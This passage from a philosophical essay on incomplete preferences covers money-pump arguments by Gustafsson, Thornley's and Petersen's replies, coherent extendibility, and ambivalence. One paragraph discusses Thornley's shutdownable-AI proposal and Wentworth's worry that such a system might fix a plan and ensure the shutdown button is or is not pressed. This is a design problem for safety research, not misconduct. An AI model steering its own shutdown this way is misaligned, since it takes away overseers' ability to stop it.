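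Economists have developed both approaches for agents with uncertain beliefs. In Truman Bewley's model, an agent prefers one act to another only if every probability function in a set supports that preference, so preferences are transitive but can have gaps. In a model of "justifiable" preferences, support from one function is enough, so preferences are complete but can be intransitive. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies a wider class of preferences that may violate both axioms. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both kinds of violation together in experimental data on choice under uncertainty. It also notes that nobody has yet built a model of incomplete preferences with cycles that keeps the standard treatment of gambles, or tested one against data. Sets of utility functions may therefore describe a reasonable person in Nadia's position better than they describe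 most people.

### A coin toss she prefers to a job

Even for Nadia, sets of utility functions can require her to prefer a gamble to a sure option when she prefers neither of the gamble's possible results to that option. Suppose she could also teach music, which scores 6 for fulfilment and 5.5 for security. Teaching is worth 5.7 at a weight of 0.4 on fulfilment and 5.8 at 0.6. The clarinet is worse than teaching at 0.4, and law is worse at 0.6, so she prefers neither of them to teaching. If she is offered a coin toss that gives her the clarinet on heads and law on tails, its expected value is 5.5 + *w*, while teaching is worth 5.5 + 0.5*w*. The toss is better at every weight, so she must prefer it to teaching.

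Many people will find this odd. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes an axiom that forbids it: an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom is incompatible with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses dominance to argue against incomplete preferences themselves. Levi's rule fits better with independence. It rules out teaching for Nadia, because on every weight she finds reasonable, either the clarinet or law is better. A rule that allowed any career to which she preferred no other would let her teach.

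Chance raises another problem for gaps in preference. Suppose a coin decides which of two envelopes contains the clarinet contract and which contains the law contract, and somebody then adds $20 to the left one. However the coin landed, Nadia has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes, since $20 is too little to settle her choice. But the left envelope gives her the same chance of each contract as the right one, with $20 more in either case, so every function in her set ranks it higher. Stochastic Dominance compares gambles by the chances they give of various outcomes, and Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine how it applies to agents with gaps. On a natural version of the principle, Nadia should take the left envelope. This seems right, since it would be strange to refuse $20 because she might be unable to compare the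 two contracts, when she doesn't know which envelope holds which.

### The money pump for completeness

Nadia holds the better-paid clarinet contract (A-plus). A recruiter offers to exchange it for the law contract (B), and then to exchange B for the original clarinet contract (A). She has no preference between A-plus and B, or between B and A, so neither trade goes against her preferences. But if she accepts both, she ends up with A when she could have kept A-plus.

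*There are no coherence theorems* credits this pump to Chang. It is weaker than the pump for cyclic preferences because Nadia's preferences never force her to accept a trade. Gustafsson agrees that it would be a poor way to make money, since she may stop after the first trade. He uses it instead to argue for a rule of caution:

1. Accepting both trades is irrational, because Nadia gives up something she could have kept for a worse version of it.
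2. If her preferences and beliefs are not irrational, at least one of the two choices must be.
3. It cannot be the choice of A over B, because she has no preference between them and A-plus is no longer available.
4. So it is the choice to give up A-plus.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So it is irrational to give up A-plus even if she would then keep B.

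The rule is that she should not give up an option for a choice between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to it. This protects her from the recruiter's two trades, but Gustafsson has designed another series of offers that exploits her caution. Suppose that Nadia now holds the original clarinet contract and that sums of up to $40 make no difference to her inability to rank the two careers. The recruiter explains all his offers in advance:

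1. She may pay $20 and keep the clarinet contract, which ends the matter.
2. If she refuses, she may pay $40 and keep the clarinet contract, which also ends the matter.
3. If she refuses again, she may exchange it for the law contract at no charge, which again ends the matter.
4. If she refuses a third time, she may keep the clarinet contract at no charge, or pay $20 and take the law contract.

At the last offer she might choose either contract. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the law contract and $20 less, and could not get her anything she prefers to the law contract, so by the rule of caution she would accept it. At the second offer, she would then be choosing between the clarinet contract for $40 and the law contract for nothing. She has no preference between these and might choose either. Refusing the first offer could thus cost her $40 instead of $20 and could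 not get her anything she prefers, so she pays the $20, even though she could have kept the clarinet contract for free.

Gustafsson concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational. He doesn't think completeness is too demanding for human minds, because he takes preferences to be dispositions to rank options when one compares them. But this defence doesn't apply to Nadia, who has compared the careers and still cannot rank them.

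### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley replies that Nadia can protect herself with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she exchanges A-plus for B, she will refuse to exchange B for A. The policy also protects her against the recruiter's longer series of offers. Once she has refused to pay $20 for the clarinet contract, she will not pay $40 for it, and once she has turned down the law contract when it was free, she will not pay $20 for it. She can therefore refuse the first three offers and keep the clarinet contract without paying anything.

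Thornley argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could make her act against a preference only if it ruled out B as worse than A and left her with C, although she preferred B to C. If her strict preferences are transitive, C is then also worse than A. So everything she could get by turning down A was worse than A, and with enough foresight she would not have turned it down. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

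Gustafsson had already considered such policies, and he doubts that rationality could require them. At the recruiter's last offer, Nadia has no preference between keeping the clarinet contract and paying $20 for the law contract. Her only reason not to pay is that she could have had the law contract for free, and Gustafsson regards that lost chance as a sunk cost.

This doesn't seem to be a problem for her. Even if past opportunities are irrelevant at the last offer, she is still permitted to keep the clarinet contract, since she prefers nothing else on offer, and she may know herself well enough to be sure that she will. Yet by Gustafsson's rule of caution, she acted irrationally when she refused to pay $20 at the start, although refusing got her the same contract for free. He accepts this consequence because his argument for the rule doesn't assume anything about how confident she is of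 her later choices. But a money pump was supposed to show that her preferences lead to a loss, and she has lost nothing. Thornley, moreover, asks whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, not whether rationality requires them. An agent that can avoid losses by following a policy doesn't need to fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid them.

Sami Petersen develops the policy into a general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). From the plans still open to it, his agent first rules out any that its preferences exclude, then avoids those that were worse than another acceptable plan available earlier. He proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain if it knows what each choice will lead to. He extends the result to cases of uncertainty for an agent that also reasons backwards from its later choices. He needs to assume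 only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle of "at least as good as" in which at least one step is a strict preference, not that they are transitive.

Critics suspect that the rule fills the gaps after all. Suppose Nadia chooses law over the better-paid clarinet contract, and the recruiter then unexpectedly offers her the original clarinet contract. She must refuse, as if she preferred law to it. Petersen accepts that unforeseen offers can have this effect, but proves that it is limited. If a person's options fall into groups, and she can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, the rule always leaves her free to choose between at least one option from each group. So Nadia will never have to treat the best clarinet contract as better or worse than the best law contract.

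In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the problem to the beginning, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favoured that plan. Petersen's post had already described a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. If the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. In his reply to Wentworth, Petersen added that an agent with gaps in its preferences might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

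The disagreement has practical consequences because Thornley hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that allow people to shut them down. A system with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown would have no reason to spend resources influencing which one happens. Wentworth fears that a system following Petersen's rule would pick a plan at the outset and then ensure either that somebody presses the shutdown button or that nobody does. Petersen answers that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this, and that the gaps have the more limited purpose of making the system not mind shifts of probability between different shutdown times. If preferences are states of mind, or dispositions that repeated choices from the same starting point would reveal, Petersen is right that the gaps survive. But Wentworth is right that a gap is of little use for safety if the system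 acts on one fixed plan from the start.

### Coherent extendibility

If gaps are permissible, coherence arguments may still limit the preferences a person does have. A natural limit, defended by James Joyce, is coherent extendibility, which requires only that a person's preferences fit into some complete ranking that satisfies all the axioms. This is the usual way to allow for the limits of a finite mind. Nadia meets the requirement because any single weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would complete her ranking in this way. A person whose preferences are not extendible could not reach such a ranking through further reflection without giving up some of the preferences she already has.

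Money pumps support this condition better than they support completeness. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura showed that preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they contain no cycle of the kind that Petersen rules out. Gustafsson's money pump against such cycles does not assume completeness. Thornley's policy does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences from this pump, because at some offer the agent will strictly prefer to break the policy.

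An extension must also handle gambles. Suppose Nadia's friend Omar prefers law to the clarinet, but prefers an even chance of the clarinet or teaching to an even chance of law or teaching. If these are his only preferences among these options, they contain no cycle, yet no utility function fits them both. Gustafsson's argument against this combination does not assume completeness either. Thornley is therefore right that Gustafsson's arguments for the full axioms of transitivity and independence fail without completeness, but arguments for weaker conditions remain. Those arguments don't cover every way preferences can fail to be extendible, since a conflict may appear only when one combines many gambles.

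Coherent extendibility also lets Nadia avoid the strange preference for the coin toss over teaching. She need not adopt every preference on which all her utility functions agree, so she can leave that pair unranked and her remaining preferences will still be extendible. But the condition is too weak to be all that rationality requires. A person with no preferences at all, not even for $10 over $5, satisfies it. And since the extended ranking must satisfy every axiom, anyone with good reasons to reject continuity also has good reasons to reject this condition.

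### Whether conflict needs objects that are not propositions

Irene's case gives the best reason to think that some conflict depends on attitudes to things or people. Irene is troubled because she both loves and hates her brother. A propositionalist might say that she loves that he brought her up and hates that he lost the savings, but these are attitudes to two different facts, and they conflict no more than being pleased with the weather conflicts with being annoyed by the traffic. An objectualist can also explain why loving and hating him is not a contradiction. She cannot judge true both the proposition that he comes for Christmas and its negation, but a brother has no negation. No rule derives preferences about Christmas from love and hatred, so it is not surprising that her feelings sometimes fail to yield a preference.

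But Greenspan's example seems to involve opposed attitudes to a single proposition, that the rival won the post. One could reply that the disappointed friend is really glad that the rival is happy and sorry that she herself lost. But one could divide Irene's love and hatred the same way, into attitudes to her brother's kindness and his recklessness. So either dividing up the objects removes the conflict in both cases, or people can be ambivalent about propositions. It is more likely that people can hold both attitudes because each responds to only part of what matters, as Thoma's partial evaluations do, than because the object of the attitudes is a person.

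Gaps in preference provide even less support for objectualism. Nadia cannot rank two careers, however detailed their descriptions. Richard Bradley has proved a representation theorem for incomplete preferences between propositions, which uses a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions instead of a single pair. Dora's conflict also concerns propositions at least as naturally as things, because her being at the dinner excludes her being at the concert. The smoker's conflict requires propositions or properties. So a propositionalist can accept all these conflicts, though she may misdescribe Irene's.
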